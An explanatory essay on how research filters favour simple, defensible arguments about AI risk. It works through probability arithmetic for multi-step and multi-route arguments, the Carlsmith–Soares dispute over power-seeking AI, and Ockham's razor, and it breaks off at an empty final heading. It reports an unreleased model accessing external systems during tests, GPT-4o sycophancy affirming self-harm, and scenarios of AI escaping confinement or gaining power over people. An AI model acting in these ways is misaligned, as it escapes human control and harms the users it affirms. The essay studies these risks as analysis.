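# Do simple, defensible arguments mislead AI alignment strategy?

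## Background: how arguments about AI risk are selected

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Many definitions also cover a system's goals and values, but scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so in practice most researchers work on behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Even that is hard to achieve, because when developers train a chatbot to give answers that users approve of, for example, it can learn to pander to their opinions.

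An AI alignment strategy is a set of decisions about how to use limited research time, money and authority: which risks to study, which methods to fund, and when to delay a release. Some of these decisions respond to events. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Many other decisions concern harms that nobody has seen yet, so the people making them have to rely on arguments.

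No one can examine every argument about AI risk, so research filters narrow them down. A *research filter* is any process that determines which claims get published, funded or acted on, such as peer review, grantmaking or a company's release decision. *Simple arguments*, which have few assumptions and few steps, tend to pass these filters, and so do *defensible arguments*, in which critics find it hard to point to a specific flaw. A *complex risk* is less likely to pass, because the case for it involves many interacting causes, many steps or many separate routes to harm.

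Advocates can explain in a page why a very capable AI system with the wrong goals could seize control from people. The case for gradual disempowerment, the idea that AI systems could slowly acquire economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer steer their own institutions, must also explain how markets, states and cultures respond to one another. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, filters that favour short, tidy arguments may leave it understudied, but if it is not, they save people unnecessary work.

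### Four things people call simplicity

Two people can each call their own argument the simpler one and both be right, because the word covers at least four properties:

- Few assumptions: the argument asks the reader to accept little without proof.
- Few steps: the chain of inference from the assumptions to the conclusion is short.
- Few causes: only a small number of things in the world have to act to bring the outcome about.
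- Ease of reading: the wording is short, familiar and clear. This belongs to the text, and the same claim can be easy to read in one version and hard in another.

Suppose a household's electricity bill rises by half in a month. Anna blames a faulty meter, which is a single cause one step from the bill. Ben thinks the seal on the fridge door has worn out, so warm air leaks in, which keeps the compressor running constantly and makes the fridge draw far more power than it should. His explanation also has a single cause, but it takes three steps to get from the seal to the power use, and each step adds an assumption. Carla lists four causes: a cold month, a new tumble dryer, a guest who stayed for a fortnight and a discount that ran out. Each is one step from the bill, and her explanation is easy to follow.

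A simple argument isn't always defensible, and an argument can be defensible for a bad reason. Anna's explanation is the simplest and the easiest to attack. The supplier can test the meter, and if it is accurate, she is wrong. Carla's explanation involves four causes but is harder to attack, because she can produce a weather record, a receipt, a calendar and a letter from the supplier. Dev says that something must have changed since last month. Nobody can refute him, but only because he has said almost nothing, and his explanation doesn't help anyone decide what to switch off.

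The distinction matters in AI debates because calls for simplicity often concern only the wording. Linch (2026), a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that introductions to AI risk contain too many extraneous details, overly complex analogies, insider disputes and jargon, and wrote an article meant to lay out the simplest case for catastrophe. Most of these are faults of presentation, which an editor could fix without changing the number of assumptions in the argument.

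### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

The simplicity of Anna's explanation is separate from its probability, which can be expressed in numbers. The figures that follow are invented.

A *prior* is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence. If one in every hundred meters that customers complain about is faulty, Anna's prior that such a meter has a fault is 1%. *Odds* express the same thing as the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false, here 1 to 99.

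The flatmates now switch off every appliance, and the meter keeps counting. Say that this would happen with 60% of faulty meters, and also with 2% of sound ones, because people forget an appliance. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, so here it is 60 divided by 2, or 30. To update the odds, multiply:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/99) × 30 = 30/99

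Odds of 30 to 99 correspond to a probability of 30/129, or about 23%. The test gave strong evidence for a fault, but the meter is still probably sound because faults were so rare before the test. A second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 5 would bring the odds to 150 to 99, a probability of about 60%. An observation that is equally likely whether or not the meter is faulty has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Anna should not count the high bill as further evidence, because everyone who complains about a meter has a high bill, and the prior of one in a hundred already takes that into account.

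### The main research filters

Conference review is the most formal of the filters. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, judge a paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and quality includes whether the claims are well supported. One set of experiments can fully support a narrow claim, but a warning that draws on economics, politics and machine learning is much harder to support in a single paper, and a sceptical reviewer needs to find only one weak step to doubt the whole argument. The conference makes some allowance for this, since theory papers need no experiments and the "Concept & Feasibility" category takes ideas too large for one paper to validate. But papers in that category must be highly original and significant, and must still support their claims strongly.

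The published record is consistent with such a preference. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% fall into three subfields: interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training. It also found that 93.8% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of AI ethics papers, and that the catastrophic risks featured in the case the field makes to the public are almost absent. These counts cover only published papers, so they cannot distinguish papers that reviewers rejected from papers that nobody wrote.

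Grantmakers often choose between projects before the research exists. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, and every applicant began with a 300-word expression of interest. That is easily enough space to propose measuring whether a model hides its abilities, but a proposal to work out how several social processes might combine to cause harm may use most of it explaining the problem. Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that it would set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, a subject it considers extremely difficult to reason about well, and it acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. None of this shows that it rejected good proposals. It encouraged people to apply even when unsure, and it asked for more detail from those who passed the first step.

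Much of the informal debate takes place on forums such as LessWrong, where readers filter arguments by voting, commenting and sharing. Wei Dai's post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, on problems that decision-makers can or cannot readily understand, drew typical responses. One commenter was suspicious of the argument because it warned against doing something good on the grounds that other people would then do something bad, but granted that this did not make it wrong. Another asked for concrete examples, and for cases in which a once obscure problem had become obviously important. These requests are fair, but they are much easier to meet when a risk has one vivid instance than when it arises from many parts acting together.

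Inside companies the criteria can be explicit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if the risk meets five conditions:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluations can follow the capability closely.
3. Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
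4. Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome with older tools.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Requiring a causal pathway and a measurement favours risks with few steps, and a slow harm that runs through many institutions could fail both conditions. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories for risks that fail. It develops their threat models further and can move them to the tracked categories later. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI split an earlier category, model autonomy. It kept AI self-improvement under close tracking but moved autonomous replication (a system copying and sustaining itself) to the research list because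 the threat model was not yet mature enough. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek.

Politicians have the least time of all. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the work of the campaign group ControlAI in the UK, where a member of Parliament typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency matters. The piece advises campaigners to avoid dense or technical pitches, because politicians are reluctant to speak about a message they cannot easily recall or repeat. It also covers how to defend a claim. Campaigners who open with "AI poses an extinction risk" have to prove it on the spot. They can instead cite the authority of the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, although this does not explain how extinction would happen.

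A strongly worded message can still win support. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) recalls that staffers and MPs predicted nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed one.

### Two opposed worries

Anyone who decides what standard arguments about AI risk must meet faces what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early on an emerging risk, they may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may systematically neglect some kinds of risk.

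Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are chiefly worried that some risks are neglected. They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample because some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect a language model's openly hostile statements about a group and train them away, while subtler biases in its associations persist. A clean record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that current evaluations assume failures are mostly local and immediately apparent, so people overlook harms that build up across tools, workflows and organisations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that good scores can then create a false sense of security.

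The opposite worry is that a lower standard lets in elaborate errors. Mistakes are harder to find in a long argument, and a critic who refutes one version may find the defenders holding another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they would like to engage with people who predict catastrophe but find "no standard argument to respond to". They run an AI company and so have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check their claim rather than dismiss it. Researchers without a company to defend have raised related objections. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who hold that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. The commenter who asked Wei Dai for examples also pointed out that legible problems may be the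 important ones, in which case a campaign for obscure problems would draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing".

These worries are compatible, because the same filter can reject true warnings and admit false ones. How often it makes each mistake depends on how high people set the standard and how well the filter separates good arguments from bad ones.

### What counts as a wrong conclusion

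The charge that simple arguments lead people to "wrong conclusions" conflates three failures. One is *false belief*, as when an official sees a high score on a safety test and wrongly concludes that the system is safe to deploy.

A *missed risk* can arise without anyone making a false claim, because either nobody assessed the danger or the tests failed to detect it. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to identify excessive sycophancy in its GPT-4o model, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

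*Misdirected effort* can happen even when the beliefs are true and the work is good, if the same people and money would have done more elsewhere. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) accepts that alignment is an important form of risk control, but argues that individually aligned systems can still form harmful collectives through competition and feedback between AI systems, people and institutions. If that is right, a team could perfect the behaviour of a single model and report its results accurately without reducing the larger danger.

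## Separating the steps and the routes in an argument

A warning about AI can be complicated because harm depends on many steps all happening, or because any one of many routes could lead to harm. Adding a required step makes the conclusion less likely or leaves its probability unchanged, while adding a route makes it more likely or leaves it unchanged. A reviewer who marks down every complicated argument is therefore right to penalize extra steps but wrong to penalize extra routes.

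A *conjunctive argument*, such as Ben's three-step explanation of the electricity bill, needs every step to hold. A *disjunctive argument* needs only one of several routes to hold. If the flatmates claim only that something in the flat is wasting power, either a worn fridge seal or a heater left on in the spare room would make them right.

You can write out an argument by putting the conclusion at the top and asking, for each claim below it, whether the conclusion could still be true if that claim were false. If not, the claim is a step. Otherwise, it either belongs to one of several routes to the conclusion or is only explanation, which makes the text longer without making the conclusion less likely.

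### The arithmetic

Take six steps, each with an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Every step looks fairly safe, but the conclusion has only a 26% chance. With routes it is easier to work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 1. For five independent routes at 5% each:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

No single route is likely, but the combined probability of the routes is close to that of the six-step argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a conjunction is at most as probable as any of its conditions, while a disjunction is at least as probable as any of them.

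Routes often share a condition. Suppose that five routes are all closed unless some condition holds, that the condition has a 50% chance, and that each route has a 10% chance if it does:

0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.20

Each route still has a 5% chance overall, so the shared condition alone lowers the total from 23% to 20%. A less likely condition lowers it further. If the condition has a 10% chance, and each route has a 50% chance given that it holds, each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the total is just under 10%, and adding more such routes could not raise it above 10%.

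Dependence between steps can help the conclusion instead. If one underlying cause tends to make all six steps true together, steps that each have an 80% chance on their own could all hold as much as 80% of the time. Multiplication gives the right answer when each figure already takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The steps in this formula don't need to be independent, but people using it need to imagine properly what they would believe once A and B had happened.

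The structure also determines how much a good criticism weakens the conclusion. Cutting one of the six steps from 80% to 20% lowers the conclusion's probability from 26% to 7%, while eliminating one of the five independent routes lowers the total only from 23% to 19%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, divides one argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would gain them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

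| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
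| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also invited readers with other forecasts of AI progress to substitute their own. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain and keeps his other figures gets about 8%.

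He himself warned that people using this method may underestimate how much the earlier premises, if true, should change their minds about the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. And catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, so the product is a lower bound on its probability. But he also pointed out that using very few premises can hide steps the argument still needs.

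### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, thought that Carlsmith had not done enough about these problems. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. The probability of an argument with *n* steps then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this effect.

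The error is called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In the standard example, described in the entry *Multiple stage fallacy* on the explanatory website Arbital, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

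A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 40%. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's ceiling:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But each stage Trump passes is evidence that he is a strong candidate, with a likelihood ratio of 90 to 40, or 2.25. Four passes multiply the odds by about 26, from 1:4 to about 6.4:1. He is now probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing both remaining stages is about 72%. Before the first stage, his chance of passing all six was about 11%. Multiplying six figures of 50% gives about 1.6%, which is seven times too low, even though 50% was right for each stage considered alone.

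Arbital adds that a forecaster can list a stage that turns out to be unnecessary, as Silver did with a final fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. It also says that a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages until the estimated probability is as small as desired. Still, Trump's nomination is one surprising event, and Arbital says that a low forecast made in advance may have been reasonable. The example illustrates the error well but doesn't show how often people make it.

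### How much of the disagreement comes from splitting?

Carlsmith and Soares each gave probabilities for a six-step version of the argument and a three-step version. The three steps are that the systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones cause catastrophe.

| Version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 5% | 85% × 95% × 95% ≈ 77% |
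| Six steps | about 5% | about 69% |

Soares's estimate fell by eight points when he used more steps, as his objection predicts, while Carlsmith's did not fall. In the three-step version, Soares's estimate is about 17 times as high as Carlsmith's. They differ by a factor of only 1.3 on feasibility, but by 2.7 on the difficulty of building safe systems and by almost 5 on whether dangerous ones would bring catastrophe. Most of the gap therefore comes from what they expect to happen. Soares thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so society would get few warnings it could survive, and would waste those it got. Carlsmith expects more warnings and a stronger response to them.

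Carlsmith's short-version figures also don't look like the result of habitual caution, since three estimates of 50% would have given 12.5%. But they are an imperfect test, because he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept his versions consistent, so he might have carried an error from one to the other. In his replies, he also accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be much closer to total loss of control than he had allowed.

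Soares also objected to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several steps. Carlsmith had restated his argument positively, as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But humanity still survives in that version if any one of the six premises fails, so survival has six routes, and cautious estimates of the premises raise its probability. As an alternative, Soares sketched a case in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make survival 22.5% likely.

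Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. The complaint that his own premises leave out routes to catastrophe is the same kind of objection, and both are fair. Someone who accepted both the 5% and the 22.5% would leave more than 70% of the probability unassigned.

### When splitting helps

None of this makes splitting a bad method in general, and Yudkowsky's description of it as "a doomed methodology", which Arbital quotes, is too strong. Splitting magnifies a consistent bias in either direction. Suppose someone gives each of six steps 80%, which makes 26% overall. If each step deserves 90%, the right answer is 53%, and they have underestimated the risk. If each deserves only 70%, the right answer is 12%, and they have overestimated it. People don't always lean towards low estimates, since in some experiments they judge a story more likely when it contains more detail.

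Jeff Kaufman had used a chain of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky had used his estimate as an especially bad example of this practice. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he saw only one main path from freezing to revival, so a chain of steps suited the problem. He had wanted a favourable answer and had set his threshold for signing up before he built the model, which makes it hard to accuse him of adding stages to get a low number.

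Kaufman's best example is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates how many people will complete each step toward, say, a purchase. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate directly. But a business can observe how many people drop out at each step, and nobody has such records for the later steps of an AI takeover. For those steps, estimating each one separately is more useful for showing where people such as Carlsmith and Soares disagree than for producing an accurate total.

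### Many routes to disaster

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala describes most discussion as focused on a single story, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could rightly object that the story piled up specific details. Concentrating on it also made people likely to miss the alternatives.

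He broke the story into separate questions and listed several answers to each. An AI system might become dangerous because its general intelligence increases rapidly, because it gains one crucial ability such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, or because power gradually shifts from people to it. It might escape, or its owners might release it because they want to keep up with competitors, wrongly believe it is safe, or are desperate. It might also stay officially confined while managers follow its advice for fear of losing their jobs if they ignore it. Combining the answers gives scenarios as different as a secret strike by one superintelligent system and a slow handover in which companies and governments come to depend on many systems.

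Sotala's scheme is a chain of steps with several routes through each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three independent ways for a system to become dangerous, at 20% each, and three independent ways for it to gain freedom of action, at 30% each. Any one combination has a 6% chance. But the chance that at least one way works at both steps is much higher:

(1 − 0.8³) × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 0.32

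A critic who shows that a particular story is unlikely has shown very little about the total.

The variety of scenarios doesn't establish a high total probability either. Sotala's list contains no probabilities, and many of the scenarios depend on the same failure, in which people give power to systems whose behaviour they can't adequately control. Some scenarios end in world domination, and others in what he calls a major strategic advantage, enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Anyone adding the probabilities of these routes has to choose one outcome first, or routes to a lesser disaster will inflate the estimate for a greater one. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) also noted that his four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage were not mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities would count some futures more than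 once.

Wei Dai goes further and regards AI risk as highly disjunctive, meaning that many separate problems could each ruin the outcome. Dai infers from this, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, that a short pause in AI development may be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one. If any one problem could ruin the outcome, success means solving all of them. With four independent problems, raising the chance of solving each from 50% to 60% lifts overall success from 6% to 13%, a gain of 7 points. Raising each from 80% to 90% lifts it from 41% to 66%, a gain of 25. The conclusion depends on the problems being separate and on each one being enough to ruin the outcome.

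The list of risks in Dai and Kokotajlo's *The main sources of AI risk* shows how hard it is to establish that separation. Dai first wrote the list partly to stress how disjunctive the risk is, but he acknowledged that it wasn't fully disjunctive, since some items were causes or subcategories of others. He suggested turning it into a graph. A graph would help a judge more than a longer list, because it would show which items depend on each other.

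A disjunctive case is open to its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. TFD points out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slight overestimates of many routes add up to a large overestimate of the total. If twenty independent routes each deserve 1%, the total is 18%, but someone who is more comfortable with 5% for each gets 64%. People rarely do this calculation in public. They are more likely to say that the case "is disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit and gives critics no number to dispute.

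### Choices for the person judging

How finely to split an argument depends on where the evidence changes. Whether companies will be able to build a system and whether they will be able to control it should be separate steps, because they call for different evidence and a person can reasonably be confident about one and doubtful about the other. If two steps rest on the same evidence, separating them mostly gives a cautious person another chance to lower the final estimate. Carlsmith advises carving an argument at its joints, so that it has exactly as many steps as the claim needs.

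It helps to estimate the probability of a short and a long version of an argument separately, ideally with different people, and to find the step responsible for any difference. The same check works for routes to an outcome. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, but also puts war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. These figures are inconsistent unless neither war would happen without the other. Anyone judging an argument should also try writing the opposite conclusion as a chain of steps, as Soares did for survival.

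A forecaster can test whether steps depend on each other by supposing the early ones came true and asking what would best explain that. If the explanation also makes a later step more likely, the forecaster should raise that step's probability or make the shared cause a separate premise. In the Trump case, that premise would be that he was an unusually effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for shared causes include a very fast rise in capabilities and general incompetence in society's response. He saw less reason to link the technical difficulty of alignment to when advanced systems arrive.

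A reader can check the probability given to one route by assuming that all the others are closed and estimating it again. If the new estimate is much lower, the original probably relied on the plausibility of the other routes. The reader can then look for any condition that every route needs and put it first, as a step with its own probability.

Missing routes are harder to notice because the argument doesn't mention them. One way to find them is to deny each step in turn and look for ways the outcome could still happen. Carlsmith found several cases this way. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a system that nobody would have chosen to release. He judged that such cases accounted for well under half of the danger.

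Another method is to add an "other" category and estimate its probability, but that estimate needs checking too. In Kaufman's first attempt at the cryonics estimate, the "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, so reasons he hadn't named dominated the result. He treated this as a fault in the model and corrected it in the next version.

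## Deciding how far simplicity counts as evidence of truth

Adding a required step to an argument can't make its conclusion more likely. Many people also accept the stronger claim that when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. This is the principle of parsimony, or Ockham's razor. A reviewer who relies on it can mark down a complicated warning about AI without finding a flaw in the warning, so it is important to know when the principle holds.

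People like simple explanations and find them easy to understand, but the philosopher of science Elliott Sober points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) that this doesn't show they are true. In a lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin, Sober explains that Isaac Newton expected the laws of nature to be simple because he believed a perfect God had made them. Anyone who leaves God out of the argument needs another justification, and nature isn't always as simple as it could be. *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth* (Kelly and Genin, 2014) gives the example of parity conservation, roughly the idea that physical processes would work the same way in a mirror image. Its simplicity seemed a strong reason to accept it, but it turned out to be false, and the physicists behind its overthrow won a Nobel Prize.

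*Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* (2025), by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, explains that scientists also mean two different things by a simple model. The model can have few components, such as causes or variables, or it can be inflexible, so that it fits only a few of the patterns the data might show. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. A formula with only one adjustable number, however, can be flexible enough to trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. Reviewers who call an argument complicated usually mean that it has many components, but most of the mathematical cases for simplicity are about flexibility.

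### Higher priors for simpler laws

In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that scientists should give simpler equations higher priors. They were considering an infinite number of possible laws, and nobody can give all of them the same prior, because infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than 1, however small each share was. One scheme that works is to rank the laws from the simplest upwards and halve the prior each time:

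1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

For the priors to sum to 1, they only need to shrink eventually. Someone could give 1/2 to the tenth law on the list and divide the other 1/2 among the rest. Observation can't settle which assignment is right, because these are first priors, Fleig-Goldstein's term in *Jeffreys’s Simplicity Postulate and subsequent discussion* for priors that contain no empirical assumptions.

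The philosopher Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. A circle, for example, is a special case of an ellipse, so "the orbit is a circle" can't be more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse of some shape". A defender of Wrinch and Jeffreys can avoid this by comparing the circle only with elongated ellipses. Neither hypothesis then contains the other, so the circle can have the higher prior without contradiction, but the defender still hasn't given a reason why it should. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues against the claim that simpler theories are more probable when other things are equal.

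### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

Another approach doesn't require the simpler hypothesis to be more probable before we see the evidence. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A more flexible one is that its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely before the tosses.

If the coin is fair, the probability of six heads is about 0.205, because 210 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain exactly six. Under the flexible hypothesis, averaging over all the possible biases makes every total from zero to ten heads equally probable, so each has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

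6 heads: 0.205 / 0.091 ≈ 2.3 to 1 for the fair coin

9 heads: 0.091 / 0.0098 ≈ 9.3 to 1 for the flexible hypothesis

The flexible hypothesis includes a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which would produce six heads more often than a fair coin would. But it also includes coins that land heads 5% or 95% of the time, which would hardly ever produce six. Averaged over all its coins, the flexible hypothesis makes six heads less likely than the fair coin does. This penalty for flexibility follows from the calculation and doesn't require assuming that the world is simple. When nine heads come up, the better fit outweighs the penalty, so the evidence favors the flexible hypothesis.

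The size of the penalty depends on how many possibilities the flexible hypothesis covers. If it includes only coins that favour heads, the fair coin's advantage after six heads falls from 2.3 to about 1.6. As with the electricity meter, the prior still matters. In Sober's example, gremlins bowling in an attic would make the noises heard there very probable, but gremlins remain a poor explanation.

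Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* that Bayesian arguments of this kind are circular, because they assume that simple possibilities are more probable. In the coin example, someone who starts with even odds between the two hypotheses gives the single value of 50% as much prior probability as all the other values put together. Someone who started with a strong enough bias towards complex possibilities would reach the opposite conclusion from the same tosses. Favouring 50% is reasonable for coins because mints make fairly symmetrical discs, which is a fact about coins rather than about simplicity.

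### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. The usual formula is:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *L* is the probability the model gives to the observed data with those parameters set to their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. The following figures are invented.

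| Model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | −50 | 104 |
| Complex, slightly better fit | 5 | −48 | 106 |
| Complex, much better fit | 5 | −45 | 100 |

Three extra parameters are worth including only if they raise ln L by more than 3, which means making the data more than about 20 times as probable. The simpler model is therefore preferred if they raise ln L by 2, but not if they raise it by 5.

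The penalty exists because extra parameters let a model fit accidents in the data. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. "Around noon" fits these times roughly. A rule that the bus cycles through exactly those three times fits them perfectly, but few people would rely on it to catch the bus on the fourth day. Akaike showed that, on average, this overfitting inflates ln L by the number of parameters, and the formula corrects for it. Norton calculates that, for a coin tossed 100 times, the criterion selects the fair-coin model if there are between 43 and 57 heads, and otherwise selects a model that estimates the coin's bias from the tosses.

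Norton stresses how much the derivation assumes. There must be plenty of data, and the true process must be one of the possibilities the model covers. It doesn't assume that nature is simple. The resulting score doesn't measure simplicity in any deep sense either, because someone can cheat by taking a two-parameter model, finding the best value for one parameter, and writing that value into the formula as if it had always been fixed. The new model makes the same predictions but gets a better score because it has only one parameter.

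The same trick can make an argument look short. Someone could define a "deployed AI system" as one that its developer can switch off, and then argue in two steps that deployed systems are safe. The most disputed assumption is in the definition, so a judge who counts only the numbered premises will miss it.

Good predictions may also be no help in choosing a policy. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that an equation might accurately predict cancer rates from the number of ashtrays in an area, but badly mispredict what would happen if the government banned ashtrays. Anyone deciding whether to restrict an AI system needs to know what the restriction would do, and a model that scores very well on prediction may get this wrong.

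### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly (2004), in *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth*, compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. A rule that always favours simple theories can't show that the truth is simple, just as the stuck thermometer can't show the temperature. Kelly argues that the preference is still useful because it leads to the truth with fewer changes of mind.

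Suppose two scientists want to know whether a law is a straight line or a curve so slight that it could take years of measurements to detect. One assumes a straight line until the data show otherwise, so she changes her mind at most once. The other starts by assuming a curve. If the measurements keep looking straight, he must eventually switch to the straight line, because otherwise he would never find the truth if the law is straight. If a curve then shows up in the data, he has to switch back, and he has changed his mind twice to her once.

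Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend this to longer series of theories. A scientist who works upwards from the simplest theory changes their mind at most *n* times if the truth lies *n* levels up. One who jumps straight to that level without evidence can have to change their mind *n* + 1 times. They also prove that choosing theories partly at random doesn't improve on working upwards.

These results concern the worst case. The scientist who assumed a curve may be lucky and never have to change his mind. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* complained that the rules seem designed to make Ockham's razor win, because they treat nature as an opponent trying to cause as many reversals as possible.

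A more serious problem is that the theorem is about reaching the truth eventually. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues that the theorem gives no reason to expect the simplest surviving theory to make better predictions tomorrow than any other theory that fits the evidence so far. People boarding an aircraft, for example, rely on aerodynamics being right about today's flight. Knowing that the engineers' method minimizes how often they will have to revise their theory would not give passengers that assurance.

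### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

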